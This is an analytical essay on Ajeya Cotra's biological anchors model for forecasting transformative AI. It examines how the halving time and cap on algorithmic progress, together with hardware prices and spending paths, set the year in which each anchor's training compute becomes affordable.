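# How algorithmic progress assumptions shape the spread of biological anchors forecasts

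## What the biological anchors model forecasts

Biological anchors is a method for forecasting when artificial intelligence could become transformative, meaning that it would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020) set out the method in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a long draft written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where she then worked. She treats computation as the limiting resource, uses facts about brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then works out when somebody could pay for it.

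Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others had been making biologically based forecasts since the 1990s. They estimated the computing power of the human brain, extrapolated the falling price of hardware, and expected human-level AI once a machine of that power became cheap, which usually put the date between 2010 and 2030. In Cotra's view, they left out the large cost of training. A computer powerful enough to run a brain is of little use without the right program, and current methods find that program through training.

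### Affording a model and having one

Cotra asks in which year a single AI project could first afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. This is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive. Her working definition of a transformative model is a single model that, if copied and put to work everywhere, would make economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of 25.

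The model measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The quantities are so large that this report counts them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and writes 1e28 for a one followed by 28 zeros. The 2020 training requirement is the number of FLOP that training a transformative model would take with the algorithms of 2020. For scale, Cotra estimates that the largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, took about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million.

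Transformative AI could arrive before or after the date when training a single large model capable of it becomes affordable. Several specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written programming, might together transform the economy sooner, or a lack of training data or simulated environments could cause a delay. Filan added that even an affordable computation takes time to run. Cotra thought that splitting the work across many machines would probably keep this delay short for the small and medium requirements, but was unsure about the largest. On balance, she guessed that the reasons for earlier and later arrival roughly cancel, and treated the affordability date as a fair stand-in for the arrival date. She also thought the uncertainty outside the model was smaller than the uncertainty within it, where the possible values for the training requirement span about 22 orders of magnitude.

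### Six anchors

Human intelligence proves that some process can produce general intelligence. The span is huge because it is unclear which process to count as the "training", or how much of it engineers would have to repeat. Cotra therefore uses six anchors, each a hypothesis that ties the training requirement to a different biological quantity.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation that one brain performs while growing up. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP per second, and 32 years is about 1e9 seconds, which gives 1e24 FLOP. She multiplies this by roughly a thousand, mainly because machine learning systems already need far more experience than people do. (AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes.)

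The evolution anchor is the total computation done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra estimates it at 1e41 FLOP by multiplying about 1e16 seconds of evolution by a standing population of 1e21 creatures, each computing about as much as a small worm (1e4 FLOP per second).

The three neural network anchors fall between these extremes, and Cotra gives them the most weight. In all three, a transformative model resembles a 2020 neural network scaled up to about 1e16 FLOP per second, ten times her estimate for the brain. She settled on a factor of ten because human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than nature's, but a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does. Such a model would have around 3e14 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and Cotra extrapolates from existing systems to estimate how much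 data it would need.

The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation but cuts the parameters to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains, and researchers might be able to do something similar. Cotra doubts they could design such an architecture quickly. She finds the anchor more plausible as a hint about how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve slow feedback.

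### Horizon length

Slow feedback is also what separates the three neural network anchors from one another. Their arithmetic is otherwise the same:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's computation per subjective second, which is the time it needs to take in as much as a person would in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to set them, with central values of 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. H is the effective horizon length, which is how long the model must act before feedback shows whether it did well. Each period of that length counts as one data point.

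The horizon can be about a second for a language model predicting the next word. It could be ten minutes for a system that learns whether it won only at the end of a ten-minute game, and it is closer to a lifetime for an animal under natural selection. The requirement rises in proportion to H.

Cotra gives a small-scale example of the formula, a hypothetical model that learns unfamiliar video games as fast as a person. The example assumes that this takes 3e9 parameters, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour. The formula then gives roughly 6.5e10 data points of 3,600 seconds each, or about 2e25 FLOP in total. At her price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, training would cost $200 million. With a one-second horizon, the same model would cost about $56,000.

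Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and divides the possibilities into three bands, each three orders of magnitude wide:

- short: one second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds
- medium: 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median of nearly nine hours
- long: 12 days to about 32 years, with a median of one year

Training may need long horizons because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Standard training methods are far less efficient, so training would have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning. Natural selection produced this ability in animals over generations lasting months or years, and Cotra takes that generation length as a naive default for the feedback time. But she also lists several ways researchers might manage with shorter horizons. Human overseers can reward steps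 that look promising long before the final result. Long chains of reasoning can break down into short steps that a model learns separately. Skills learned over minutes may also carry over to longer tasks. For example, OpenAI's Dota system played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about 20.

The net effect of these considerations depends heavily on details nobody knew in 2020. In one toy calculation, Cotra assigns a fraction q of the training data to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to a horizon of 32 years. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 shortens the effective horizon from 4.4 years to 15 minutes, which cuts the training requirement by a factor of about 150,000.

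### Medians and weights

Cotra gives each anchor a probability distribution several orders of magnitude wide, then trims it at the low end. She argues that if a few million dollars' worth of computation were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have built one already, or at least something with massive economic impact. She therefore rules out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and discounts those between 1e23 and 1e27 on a sliding scale. The trimming removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, which moves its median from 1e27 to 1e28. It removes about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's probability and hardly changes the others.

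Finally, she weights the anchors. A weight is her probability that the smallest sufficient amount of computation, with 2020 methods, follows that anchor's distribution.

| Anchor | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% |
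| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | none given | 10% |

Other summaries give slightly different figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that published a visual guide to the model in 2022, gives the short-horizon anchor a weight of 15% and the long-horizon anchor 20%. In Cotra's own text, the three anchors that require the least compute total 35%, which is possible only if the short-horizon anchor has 20%. Epoch AI also lists medians of 1e32, 1e33 and 1e37 for the short-horizon, genome and long-horizon anchors. Rounding probably explains most of the difference in medians. The median horizons of the short, medium and long bands are a factor of a thousand apart, so if the medium-horizon anchor is at 3e34, the other two should be near 3e31 and 3e37, about halfway between the differing figures on a logarithmic scale.

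The weights are the most subjective part of the exercise, as Cotra acknowledges, and most of the criticism she had received by 2021 concerned them. Some readers thought the compute in the lifetime anchor would be enough to train transformative AI, while others thought nothing much below the evolution anchor would be. The median changed little when she gave equal weight to all six anchors, or to the neural network anchors alone. But weighting all six equally noticeably changed the probability of transformative AI within five or ten years.

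The last row of the table covers the possibility that even the computation in the evolution anchor would not be enough. Cotra had no way to estimate how much would be needed in that case, so she assumes that transformative AI would not arrive this century. The forecast therefore cannot rise above 90% before 2100, whatever happens to technology or budgets.

### From requirements to dates

The 2020 requirement is the first of four inputs. The second is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that lower the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra describes it with a halving time and a cap on the total reduction. The third is the price of hardware, expressed as FLOP per dollar, and the fourth is the amount that the largest project would spend on one training run. Multiplying the last two gives affordable compute, and an anchor's requirement comes within reach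 in the first year when

spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ 2020 requirement ÷ reduction from algorithmic progress

The forecast date depends only on the ratio between the training compute required and the training compute a developer can buy. Better algorithms that cut the requirement tenfold bring the date forward as much as a tenfold larger budget or a tenfold fall in hardware prices.

In any one run of the model, spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress each follow a single path, but the requirement is a distribution. Each anchor's probability for a given year is therefore the share of its distribution that lies within reach. Across all years, these probabilities form a rising curve for each anchor, and the forecast is the sum of the six curves, each multiplied by its weight. As an invented example, suppose the probabilities in some year were 90% for the lifetime anchor, 80% for the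 short horizon, 60% for the genome, 50% for the medium horizon, 20% for the long horizon and 5% for evolution. The weighted contributions would be 4.5, 16, 6, 15, 3 and 0.5 points, for a total of 45%, with more than two thirds of that coming from the short- and medium-horizon anchors.

Epoch AI reports that, with Cotra's best-guess inputs, the probability that the computation is affordable is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Hadshar, in a comparison of forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 46% for 2050. The probability passes 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, dates that also appear in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The probability rises fastest early on, by about two percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.6 a year after that. By 2100 it is still 12 points below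 its 90% ceiling, so much of the weight on the most demanding hypotheses is on computation that stays unaffordable all century.

The exact year deserves little weight. Cotra called her estimates "very much in flux" when she shared the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method as a way to set limits on plausible dates. He ran Open Philanthropy and was hardly neutral, but his interpretation seems right for a model whose main input is uncertain by 22 orders of magnitude.

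Cotra ran the model with a conservative and an aggressive set of inputs as well as her best guess. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the resulting probabilities of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% under the conservative set, 18% under the best guess and 45% under the aggressive set. Because the sets differ in several inputs at once, these probabilities cannot show which input accounts for most of the difference.

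The inputs also overlap somewhat. Cotra expected researchers to get better at shortening horizons, and thought that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Most people would call that algorithmic progress, but her model handles horizon length through fixed weights on the anchors, separately from the halving time and the cap. With that caveat, the question is how much of the gap between the early and late dates comes from the algorithmic inputs, and how much from the size of the anchors, the price of hardware and the willingness to spend.

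## The two algorithmic settings: halving time and cap

Two numbers describe algorithmic progress for each anchor. The halving time, h, is the number of years better methods take to halve the training requirement. The cap, C, is the largest total reduction the model allows by 2100, in orders of magnitude. With a cap of 3, the requirement can fall to a thousandth of its 2020 value but no further.

A simplified formula combines the two. If R0 is an anchor's 2020 requirement and t is the number of years since 2020, then

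R(t) = R0 × max(2^(−t/h), 10^(−C))

The term 2^(−t/h) halves every h years, while 10^(−C) is a fixed floor, so the requirement falls at a steady rate until it reaches the floor and then stays there. For example, the medium-horizon anchor starts at 3e34 FLOP, with a halving time of two years and a cap of 3. After ten years, five halvings bring it down to about 1e33. After 20 years, ten halvings would reduce it by a factor of 1,024, but the cap limits the reduction to a factor of 1,000, so the requirement is 3e31 and remains so in 2060 and 2090.

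The settings lower every value in an anchor's probability distribution by the same factor, so the curve keeps its shape and shifts towards smaller requirements. The medians alone are therefore enough to follow the effect.

### Sudden stop or gradual levelling off

The abrupt halt at the cap is a simplification. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 study of the computing side of the forecast, describes Cotra's curves for algorithms, hardware prices and spending as logistic, meaning that each improves at a constant exponential rate at first and saturates later. If the logistic curve applies to efficiency itself, the formula adds its two terms (with a small correction) instead of taking the larger:

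R(t) = R0 × [10^(−C) + (1 − 10^(−C)) × 2^(−t/h)]

The two versions differ most when the simple one reaches its floor. The logistic requirement is then about twice as high, but the gap shrinks to less than 10% within another four halving times. This difference hardly matters because the possible requirements span 22 orders of magnitude.

The difference would be larger if the levelling off applied to the number of orders of magnitude gained, because progress would then start to slow almost at once. Suppose the evolution anchor began at its usual rate and approached its cap of five orders of magnitude exponentially. By the time the simple formula had reached all five, this curve would have reached 3.2, leaving the requirement about 70 times higher. Under either reading, gradual levelling off makes progress slower than in the simple formula, so the simple formula gives the most favourable picture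 of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a later forecasting tool, also combines a growth rate with a limit and has growth fall towards zero near that limit.

### The best-guess values

The table below gives Cotra's best guesses and two quantities that follow from the simple formula. Cotra released a template spreadsheet for readers to enter their own numbers.

| Anchor | Halving time (years) | Cap (orders of magnitude) | Median requirement, 2020 to 2100 (FLOP) | Reduction after 10 years | Years until the cap binds |
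|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 | 2 | 1e28 to 1e26 | 7-fold | 23 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 | 2 | 1e31 to 3e29 | 10-fold | 20 |
| Genome | 3 | 3 | 3e33 to 3e30 | 10-fold | 30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 | 3 | 3e34 to 3e31 | 32-fold | 20 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2 | 4 | 1e38 to 1e34 | 32-fold | 27 |
| Evolution | 2 | 5 | 1e41 to 1e36 | 32-fold | 33 |

In the short-horizon row, the requirement falls from 1e31 to 3e29, a factor of about 33, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, although Cotra sets the cap for that anchor at 2 orders. Progress levelling off near the cap cannot explain the shortfall, because the lifetime anchor has the same cap and a slower halving time, yet its stated requirement falls by the full 2 orders. Rounding is a more likely explanation: if the short-horizon median is really near 3e31, as the spacing of the horizon bands suggests, a hundredfold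 reduction gives the stated 3e29.

Algorithmic progress narrows the gap between the anchors but leaves most of it. The lifetime and evolution medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart in 2020 and still 10 apart in 2100, even with every cap fully used.

### When the cap takes over

The cap binds when 2^(−t/h) equals 10^(−C). Taking logarithms gives

t = C × h ÷ 0.301

where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2, the fraction of an order of magnitude that one halving delivers. The results run from 20 years for the short- and medium-horizon anchors to 33 for evolution, or from 2040 to 2053 if progress starts in 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* notes that Cotra's forecasts run from 2025 to 2100, and starting the clock in 2025 would make each of these dates five years later.

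In the simple formula, no cap has any effect before 2040, and only the halving times matter. Raising the medium-horizon cap from 3 to 10 orders of magnitude would not change that anchor's requirement in 2035. The medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors share a halving time of two years, so their requirements fall at the same rate until 2040, when all three have fallen by a factor of 1,000. The medium-horizon requirement then stops falling, while the long-horizon requirement falls for about seven more years and the evolution requirement for about 13.

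By 2053 every anchor has reached its floor. After that, a faster halving time would change nothing, and only a higher cap could lower a requirement further. The forecast therefore includes no algorithmic progress for nearly half a century. Whether software could bring a very demanding anchor within reach late in the century depends on the cap, while a forecast for the 2030s depends on the halving time.

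### Where the halving times came from

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar) quotes Cotra's account of her evidence, which came mainly from Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Hernandez and Brown took six leading open-source models for ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, published between 2012 and 2019. They trained each one until it matched the performance of AlexNet, which had set the standard in 2012, and counted the FLOP this took. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, which is about five and a half halvings in seven years. The trend through all six models gives one halving every 16 months.

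Hernandez and Brown also reported a longer trend from outside machine learning. Between 1996 and 2017, the time the best commercial software took to solve a standard set of mixed integer programs, a type of optimisation problem, halved about every 13 months on the same hardware.

The other source was Grace (2013), *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which Cotra chose not to examine in detail. Grace wrote mostly before the deep learning boom and mostly about other kinds of problems, and the results were hard to convert into computation saved on a fixed task. Cotra relied on Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, who thought the six domains were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, which summarises Grace's findings, reports steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy for various forms of machine learning, faster recent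 progress on some vision tasks, and inconsistent gains on some optimisation problems. One reason such results are hard to convert is that a slowdown in accuracy gains does not show how quickly the computation needed to reach a given accuracy was falling.

Cotra then lengthened the halving times, because she expected both sources to overstate progress on a transformative task. Image classification and integer programming have simple benchmarks that many researchers can work on directly. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so researchers can't measure how much a new method reduces the compute needed to train one, and any reduction has to come as a by-product of other work. She also thought a transformative model might depend on several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and motor control, each needing its own advances.

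An invented example shows how much the last point can matter. Suppose that three abilities took the same amount of compute to train in 2020, and that the compute needed halves every 16 months for two of them but only every four years for the third. After eight years, the first two each need 1/64 as much compute and the third needs a quarter as much, so the total has fallen about elevenfold. The overall halving time is 2.3 years, well within Cotra's range, even though two of the three abilities improved as fast as image classification.

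Cotra saw "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment and expected that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction. She gave no explicit multiplier, so Hadshar estimated one. If the low end of the unadjusted range was about 14 months, a final value of 24 months implies a factor of 1.7. Relative to the 16-month ImageNet trend alone, the factor is 1.5 for the anchors with two-year halving times, 2.25 for those with three-year halving times, and 2.6 for the lifetime anchor.

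Because the formula caps algorithmic progress, this adjustment changes each anchor's requirement only temporarily. Without the adjustment, the medium-horizon anchor's requirement would halve every 16 months and reach the cap in 13 years instead of 20. At that point it would be ten times lower than in Cotra's version. The gap would then close, and the two would be identical from 2040 onwards. Across all six anchors, the widest gap is between 1 and 1.7 orders of magnitude. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues later estimated a halving time of about eight months, which would reach the same caps even sooner.

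### Where the caps came from

The caps rest on much less evidence than the halving times. The trends Cotra used for the halving times show no obvious ceiling, and her caps look low beside them. The 44-fold gain in image classification over seven years is 1.6 orders of magnitude, which is most of what she allows the short-horizon anchor for the rest of the century. The integer programming trend amounts to about 19 halvings in 21 years, or 5.8 orders of magnitude, which is more than she allows even the evolution anchor over 80 years.

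There are two arguments for a low cap. A field may make its easiest gains early, in which case the years after AlexNet are a poor guide to the decades after 2020. Matching AlexNet is also an easy target for later models, and savings at that level may not carry over to a task at the limit of what anyone can do. But these arguments support having some cap, not a cap of 2 orders of magnitude in particular.

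Physical limits don't determine the cap either. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that better software could raise effective compute, which counts efficiency gains as extra hardware, by about 12 orders of magnitude, possibly more. The estimate leaves out human constraints, and Forethought adds that progress could slow long before reaching such limits. A cap of 2 to 5 orders is therefore best understood as a guess about how much improvement researchers will actually find by 2100.

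Cotra said that, of the four main components of her model, she had spent "the least time thinking about" algorithmic progress. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes her as calling her forecasts for hardware prices, algorithms and spending "much more tentative and unstable" than her distributions for the training requirement. It also objects that she entered these forecasts as single numbers, so the model treats a two-year halving time as known. With a halving time of 1.5 years, the medium-horizon requirement would fall by 2 orders of magnitude in a decade, and with four years by only 0.75. Her best-guess forecast leaves out both values, although neither looks unreasonable on her evidence.

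### Slack or a hard problem

Cotra gave each anchor its own settings because she thought a larger compute requirement left more room for improvement. Further savings should be hard to find if the lifetime anchor is right, because 2020 methods would already be fairly close to the brain in efficiency. If the evolution anchor is right, 2020 methods are extremely wasteful, and researchers should be able to find savings faster and for longer.

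The human brain provides some support for this argument. Cotra's central estimate is that a person's brain uses 1e24 FLOP by adulthood, so any larger requirement exceeds what at least one known learning process uses. This comparison favors the brain, which starts life with a design that evolution had already found. The short-horizon median is 7 orders of magnitude above 1e24, with a cap of 2 orders of magnitude, while the evolution median is 17 above, with a cap of 5. The cap is 29% to 32% of this distance for five of the six anchors and 50% for the lifetime anchor. The caps are close to what Cotra would have chosen by assuming that researchers would close a little under a third of the gap this century, though this may be a coincidence of round numbers.

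But a requirement can also be large because the task is hard. The requirement equals the least computation any method could use for the task, multiplied by the waste in 2020 methods. If that product is large, both factors are more likely to be large. It is therefore reasonable for Cotra to give a more demanding anchor a higher cap, and to raise the cap by much less than the requirement. From the short-horizon anchor to the evolution anchor, the requirement grows by 10 orders of magnitude and the cap by 3.

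The three neural network anchors differ only in horizon length, so a better architecture or learning rule that needs fewer data points should help all of them about equally. If such improvements are worth at most 2 orders of magnitude, as the short-horizon cap implies, then the long-horizon anchor's other 2 orders have to come from shortening the horizon a hundredfold, which would reduce the median horizon from a year to less than four days. The medium-horizon anchor's one extra order would require a tenfold reduction, from a median of nearly nine hours to under one.

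Those savings count as slack only if Cotra's suggested ways of shortening horizons work well enough. Evidence that they do would make the long-horizon anchor's larger cap easier to justify, but it would also count against the anchor itself, so the anchor would matter less.

The case for slack is stronger for the evolution anchor. Its 1e41 FLOP covers a blind search by mutation and selection, whereas engineers can use gradients to tell which way to adjust each parameter. As Epoch AI points out, the genome anchor assumes a similarly structured search that uses gradients and is far more efficient. The genome anchor's median is 3e33 FLOP, about 7.5 orders of magnitude lower. If researchers starting from the evolution anchor learned to search that efficiently, they would cut the compute requirement by more than the 5 orders of magnitude its cap allows.

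The shorter halving times for the larger anchors are harder to justify. Cotra lengthened the measured halving times because researchers cannot work on a transformative task directly and must rely on proxies. That problem should be worst for the largest anchors. Nobody can run an experiment anywhere near 1e38 or 1e41 FLOP, and researchers, like models, learn slowly from a task that takes a year to give feedback. Yet she lengthened the halving time least for these anchors. Having more waste to remove might make up for poor feedback, but her argument gives no reason to expect it to do so by this much.

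Later research offers a different reason for the same pattern. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that many past improvements to language models had a larger advantage over older methods when the models used more computation. MIT FutureTech's *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reaches a similar conclusion, and finds that progress for small models has been several orders of magnitude smaller than people had thought. If this continued, larger requirements would fall faster because good methods save proportionally more computation at scale, whether or not the larger task had more waste to begin with.

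This is only modest support for Cotra's numbers. The evidence comes from language models trained with a tiny fraction of the computation in the long-horizon or evolution anchors. MIT FutureTech, a laboratory that studies trends in computing, also found that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the algorithm chosen for comparison. The same series of models can show exponential improvement over one baseline and none over another. Cotra's halving times measure progress against the methods of 2020, while the 16-month trend behind them uses AlexNet as the baseline, so even an accurate figure for one may not hold for the other.

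## How anchor size, spending and hardware set the crossing year

An anchor's crossing year is the first year in which affordable compute reaches its training requirement. Cotra's inputs for budgets and prices are simple enough that we can calculate this year by hand for each anchor's median. The calculation shows why the same change to an algorithmic setting can move one anchor's date by a few months and another's by decades.

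### Hardware prices

In 2020 a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP. Cotra assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys about 4e17 FLOP in 2025. Cotra also assumes that prices level off after six orders of magnitude of improvement. Hardware improved by twice as many orders of magnitude between the 1960s and the 2020s, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*. Six orders of magnitude take 50 years at the assumed pace, so prices stop falling around 2070 counting from 2020, or around 2075 counting from 2025. The calculations below use 2070.

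The halving time of 2.5 years is a compromise between two trends. From 2008 to 2018 the price of computation halved about every 3.5 years, but the older trend was faster and had continued through more than one change of hardware technology. Hadshar quotes Cotra's reasoning that the recent trend is probably more informative and probably reflects diminishing returns in chip manufacturing, but that it makes little sense to extend one slow decade over a period several times longer. NVIDIA's A100 chip, released in 2020, also looked more like a return to halving every 2 to 2.5 years.

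Cotra also listed specific improvements she could foresee over roughly 20 years. She expected a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors and a factor of 6 from designing chips for deep learning. Three further factors of 2 would come from cheaper production, as manufacturers spread their development costs over longer product lives and larger volumes. Together these make a factor of 144, equivalent to halving about every 2.8 years. Halving every 2.5 years would give a factor of 256, so the remainder has to come from improvements she could not name or from something more exotic, such as optical computing.

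She was most confident in this forecast up to about 2040, and thought that, of all her numbers, her hardware estimates were the most likely to be "knowably mistaken". In 2022 she partly corrected them, raising her figure for 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar. Hadshar lists three reasons: the A100 delivered two to three times more computation per dollar than the chip she had used as a reference, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental prices she had assumed, and developers were using about half of their chips' theoretical capacity instead of a third. The calculations below use the 2020 inputs because those produced the original forecast.

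### Spending on one training run

In Cotra's spending path, the cost of the largest training run rises from around $1 million for AlphaStar to $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. After that, it grows with that economy at 3% a year.

The first stage requires spending to double about every six months for five years. Cotra thought this was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. She expected several companies to pay a few hundred million dollars for a training run that produced little more than promising research.

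For the second stage, she worked backwards from 2040. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and large technology companies tended to have market values about ten times their cash. She guessed that such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project that might produce transformative AI, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion to its cash. A project costing hundreds of billions therefore seemed possible by 2040. She estimated that a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the computation for its final training run, and settled on $100 billion for the run.

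Spending must double every 2.3 years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, and Cotra describes this as about two years. In their summaries, Epoch AI says she used two years and Hadshar says 2.5. Doubling every two years would bring spending to about $180 billion in 2040, above Cotra's $100 billion target.

The ceiling of 1% of GDP for a single training run is based on two American megaprojects. By Cotra's figures, the Manhattan Project cost 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost 3.6% over its four peak years. The ceiling looks high by comparison. If the whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the final run, it would consume 2% to 10% of a year's GDP, and even the low end exceeds the Manhattan Project. Cotra defends the ceiling by arguing that AI would be worth more, economically and strategically, than either project.

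Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of American GDP in 2021 at $233 billion. If GDP grows 3% a year, this ceiling rises to about $440 billion by the middle of 2042, when spending on Cotra's path reaches it. If spending doubled every 2.5 years instead, it would reach the ceiling in 2047.

Spending could also reach the ceiling much sooner. The same study estimates that the cost of training machine learning systems grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year up to July 2022, more than three times as fast as Cotra's path after 2025. If spending started at $1 billion in 2025 and grew at that rate, it would reach the ceiling around 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that funding cannot keep growing at the present rate beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, it argues, a repeat of this decade's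 growth in training compute would take until about 2050.

A government could also spend at the ceiling straight away. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American project with a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks could carry out a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, even allowing for limits on electric power. Cotra's inputs give a similar figure, with 1% of GDP buying about 3e29 FLOP at her hardware price for that date. Her gradual spending path does not reach 2e29 FLOP until about 2035.

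### From growth rates to a year

Multiplying the two paths gives affordable compute. These figures and all the crossing years below come from a simplified calculation in which each trend runs at a constant rate and then stops abruptly.

| Year | Largest run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4e17 | 4e26 |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 2e18 | 9e27 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 3e19 | 5e30 |
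| 2050 | $550 billion | 4e20 | 2e32 |
| 2060 | $740 billion | 7e21 | 5e33 |
| 2070 | $990 billion | 1e23 | 1e35 |
| 2100 | $2.4 trillion | 1e23 | 2e35 |

Affordable compute grows by more than eight orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2070, then by less than half an order of magnitude in the next 30 years.

To combine these trends with algorithmic progress, it helps to express them all in the same unit. Anything that doubles or halves every d years changes by 0.301 ÷ d orders of magnitude a year:

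- hardware, halving in price every 2.5 years: 0.12
- spending, doubling every two years: 0.15
- spending at the ceiling, growing 3% a year: 0.013
- algorithms, halving the requirement every two years: 0.15

Since the three factors multiply, their rates add. Take the gap to be the number of orders of magnitude between an anchor's requirement and the 4e26 FLOP that a project can afford in 2025. Then

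crossing year = 2025 + gap ÷ (hardware rate + spending rate + algorithmic rate)

For example, the short-horizon anchor has a median requirement of 1e31 FLOP, which is 4.4 orders of magnitude above 4e26 FLOP. Its halving time of three years gives an algorithmic rate of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year. Adding the spending and hardware rates brings the total to 0.37, which closes the gap in about 12 years and puts the crossing in 2037.

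The formula holds only while all three rates stay constant. If one trend reaches its limit before the gap closes, the time left from that point is the remaining gap divided by the new, lower total rate.

### What one order of magnitude costs

Once algorithmic progress reaches an anchor's cap, only spending and hardware can close the remaining gap. How much delay each missing order of magnitude adds then depends on when it has to be made up.

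| Period | Growth in affordable compute (orders a year) | Years per order of magnitude | Years per factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to mid-2042 | 0.27 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Mid-2042 to 2070 | 0.13 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| After 2070 | 0.013 | 78 | 23 |

In the first period, spending grows and hardware improves quickly. Once spending reaches its ceiling, nearly all growth in affordable compute comes from better hardware, and each additional order of magnitude takes twice as long. After 2070 hardware stops improving too, so affordable compute can grow only as fast as the economy. At 3% a year, it takes 78 years to grow tenfold.

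If algorithms could still halve the requirement every two years, covering an order of magnitude would take 2.4 years in the first period, 3.5 in the second and 6 after 2070. The 6-year figure never applies under Cotra's best-guess settings, because every anchor reaches its cap on algorithmic progress by 2058, even if progress starts in 2025. The model therefore allows no further algorithmic progress in the later decades, when it would help most.

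A small change in a cap can move a date by decades. A hypothetical anchor whose requirement has fallen to 1e35 FLOP by the time its cap binds would cross in 2070, just as hardware levels off. Raising the cap by half an order of magnitude would lower the requirement to about 3e34 FLOP and bring the crossing forward four years, to 2066. Lowering the cap by the same amount would leave the requirement at about 3e35 FLOP and delay the crossing by 39 years, to 2109, which is beyond the end of Cotra's forecast. The evidence for the caps is not precise enough to distinguish between such values.

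The same is true of any other input that shifts the gap. A threefold error in the brain's computing power, or in the share of GDP a government would spend, moves a crossing in the 2030s by about two years and one in the 2050s by nearly four. Near the end of the century, an error of that size determines whether a crossing happens at all.

### A worked example: the medium-horizon anchor

Cotra gives the most weight to the medium-horizon anchor, which has a median requirement of 3e34 FLOP. Algorithmic progress halves this requirement every two years, up to a maximum reduction of three orders of magnitude. If algorithmic progress and the other trends all start in 2025, the requirement exceeds affordable compute by 7.9 orders of magnitude in that year.

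The gap between required and affordable compute closes by 0.42 orders of magnitude a year until spending reaches its ceiling in mid-2042, a total of 7.4 orders in 17.6 years. The remaining half an order closes at 0.28 a year, which takes a little under two years. The crossing comes in early 2044 at about 4e31 FLOP, when the training run costs around $460 billion.

The date responds very unevenly to the speed of algorithmic progress:

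| Algorithmic progress from 2025 | Cap | Crossing year | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2066 | $880 billion |
| Halving every 3.5 years | 3 orders | 2050 | $550 billion |
| Halving every 2 years | 3 orders | 2044 | $460 billion |
| Threefold a year | 3 orders | 2043 | $450 billion |
| Threefold a year | none | 2036 | $40 billion |

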